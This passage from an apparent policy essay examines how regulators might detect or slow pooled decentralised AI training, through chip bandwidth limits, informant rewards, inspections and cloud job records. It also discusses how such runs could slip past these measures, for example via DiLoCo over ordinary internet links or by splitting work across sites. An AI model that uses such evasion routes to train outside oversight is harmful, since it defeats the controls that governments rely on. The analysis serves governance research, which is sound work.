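Regulators could limit how chips communicate, which would slow joint runs rather than detect them. Under the "fixed set" idea, a manufacturer would sell chips in groups called pods. Chips could exchange data at full speed within their pod but only very slowly with chips outside it. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable version, in which each chip checks another chip's identity before exchanging data and connects to no more than a permitted number of chips. A regulator could later raise or lower that number.

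Current chips can't enforce either version. O'Gara and colleagues note that the H100 can encrypt data on its connection to a server's main processor, but probably needs similar hardware for the faster links directly between chips. Chips and network switches can also detect only their immediate neighbours, so they can't easily determine the size of the whole cluster. Operators of large clusters regularly replace broken chips, so a fixed set would have to accept replacements without accepting additional chips.

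*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a US policy proposal, would apply such features to the kind of buyer in this example. It would set a much lower limit on small purchases in some countries. Buyers there could get more chips, up to the old limit of 1,700, only if the chips had a "High Security" certificate. The proposal lists fixed sets as one way a manufacturer might earn the certificate.

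A fixed set would prevent pooling only if its outside connection were slow enough. Ansari describes a limit of 1 gigabyte per second, which goes back to a US government request for comments. That is eight times as fast as the 1 gigabit per second connections in the earlier DiLoCo example, so it wouldn't affect the thirty holders' run.

Scher and Thiergart propose a far stricter limit and put it in the networking equipment, so that it would also work with existing chips. They start from the traffic that one pod of 128 H100s needs if it trains a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B together with other pods:

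| Step in the calculation | Traffic per pod, each way |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism, exchanging gradients every 6.2 seconds | 131 gigabytes per second |
| Distributed training that sends a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often | 13.1 megabytes per second |
| Limit that would make such a run about 100 times slower | About 125 kilobytes per second, or 1 megabit per second |

Running a finished model takes much less bandwidth, because the pod only has to receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod needs at most 85 kilobytes per second, which fits under the limit. Loading the model under that limit would take about 75 days, so the equipment would have to allow occasional fast transfers. Inspectors and cameras would check that nobody had altered the equipment. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as high and think the system could be ready in less than two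 years.

At 1 megabit per second, sending one 4-bit update of the 100-billion-parameter model would take more than four and a half days, compared with less than seven minutes at the speed in the earlier example. So the limit would be effective against DiLoCo as it works today. However, 128-chip pods would also stop each holder from training its own model on all its chips. A regulator could avoid this by treating each holder's 1,700 chips as one pod and restricting only the connections to other holders. It could then lift the restriction for a licensed pool.

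Better training methods are the main threat to such limits. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their assumptions about distributed training are rough and that regulators may have to tighten the limit over time. The limit also wouldn't do much about holders who supply text to a single trainer, because generating text requires little bandwidth. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken limits on cluster size and methods that verify what a cluster is computing the most. It should have less effect on location checks and on licences that a chip needs to run, because these apply to each chip separately.

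### Informants and inspections

A pool involves more people who could reveal it than a single large site does. Thirty organisations have to negotiate who trains what and who gets the model, and each has managers who approve the work, engineers who run it and perhaps lawyers who read the agreement. Rahman argues that a developer with hundreds or thousands of sites likewise needs far more people to buy, install and maintain the hardware, any of whom might report it.

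A simple model shows how quickly the risk grows. If n people know about a run and each independently has a probability p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose five people at each site know about the joint run, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. With one site, the chance of a report is about 5%. With thirty sites, it is about 78%. The 1% is an assumption, and people in the same organisation face similar pressures, so they don't decide independently. Only people who know what the chips are doing can report a joint run. Even so, measures that force a pool to use more sites also create more potential informants.

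Rewards could make reports more likely. Rahman proposes a reward programme for reports of unauthorised training, modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip-export rules. Rahman's programme would need no new hardware, so it could start immediately. But one country can't easily reach or protect people who work for another government.

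Inspectors can follow up such reports. Ansari rates physical inspections as usable now, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Rahman cites the 18 short-notice inspections a year that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear sites from 2011 to 2022.

Random visits at that rate would rarely find a pool. Epoch AI counts 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide, enough for more than 9,000 holders with 1,700 chips each. Eighteen random inspections among that many holders would have only about a 6% chance of reaching any of the pool's thirty members. Inspectors therefore need a lead from an informant, a cloud company or a registry. They also need the right to read logs and software as well as count chips. Once they find one member, its records may identify the rest. Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time, because newer training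 methods let a run continue after losing some of its members.

### Whether monitoring can last

In Transformer's article, the compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that fears about decentralised training are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train frontier models, even across several sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies can share information to catch customers who split a run between providers. In their view, each site would still be too large to hide, and laying fibre between the sites would require conspicuous construction.

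This is convincing for frontier developers today, but less so for a world with small compute allowances, where the dozen owners might become thousands. DiLoCo also removes the need for new fibre. According to the article, reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder because it needs less communication between sites. INTELLECT-2 has since shown that this kind of training can work over the internet.

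Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, partly because of better distributed training and the spread of chips. Both would be difficult to reverse, and nobody knows how much of either would be too much. Barnett agrees that a fairly small number of large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. The computing power outside them can still be dangerous, even if it is a tiny share of the total. The thirty holders' 51,000 chips, for example, are only about 0.3% of Epoch AI's worldwide count.

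The disagreement is partly about what a regulator has to detect. Barnett and Rahman both work at MIRI, and they judge monitoring against MIRI's draft treaty, which bans any run above 10^24 operations. Heim and Pilz are concerned with tracking frontier training, which takes vastly more compute. Monitoring could easily be good enough to track frontier training and still miss runs that the treaty would ban.

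Ansari also sees limited time to act, for a different reason. Governments can require new features in AI chips because only a few companies make advanced ones. The most ambitious features, such as meters that count a chip's operations, would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If other countries learn to make advanced chips within those five and a half to eight years, governments may no longer have a small group of manufacturers to regulate.

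Barnett suggests that governments could limit direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power instead. This wouldn't have to wait for new chips. The thirty holders would then use their allowances in large data centres, where cloud companies record every job. They could still train alone, or together with permission. To find an undeclared pool, the cloud companies would need the legal authority to compare different customers' jobs, including jobs at rival cloud companies.
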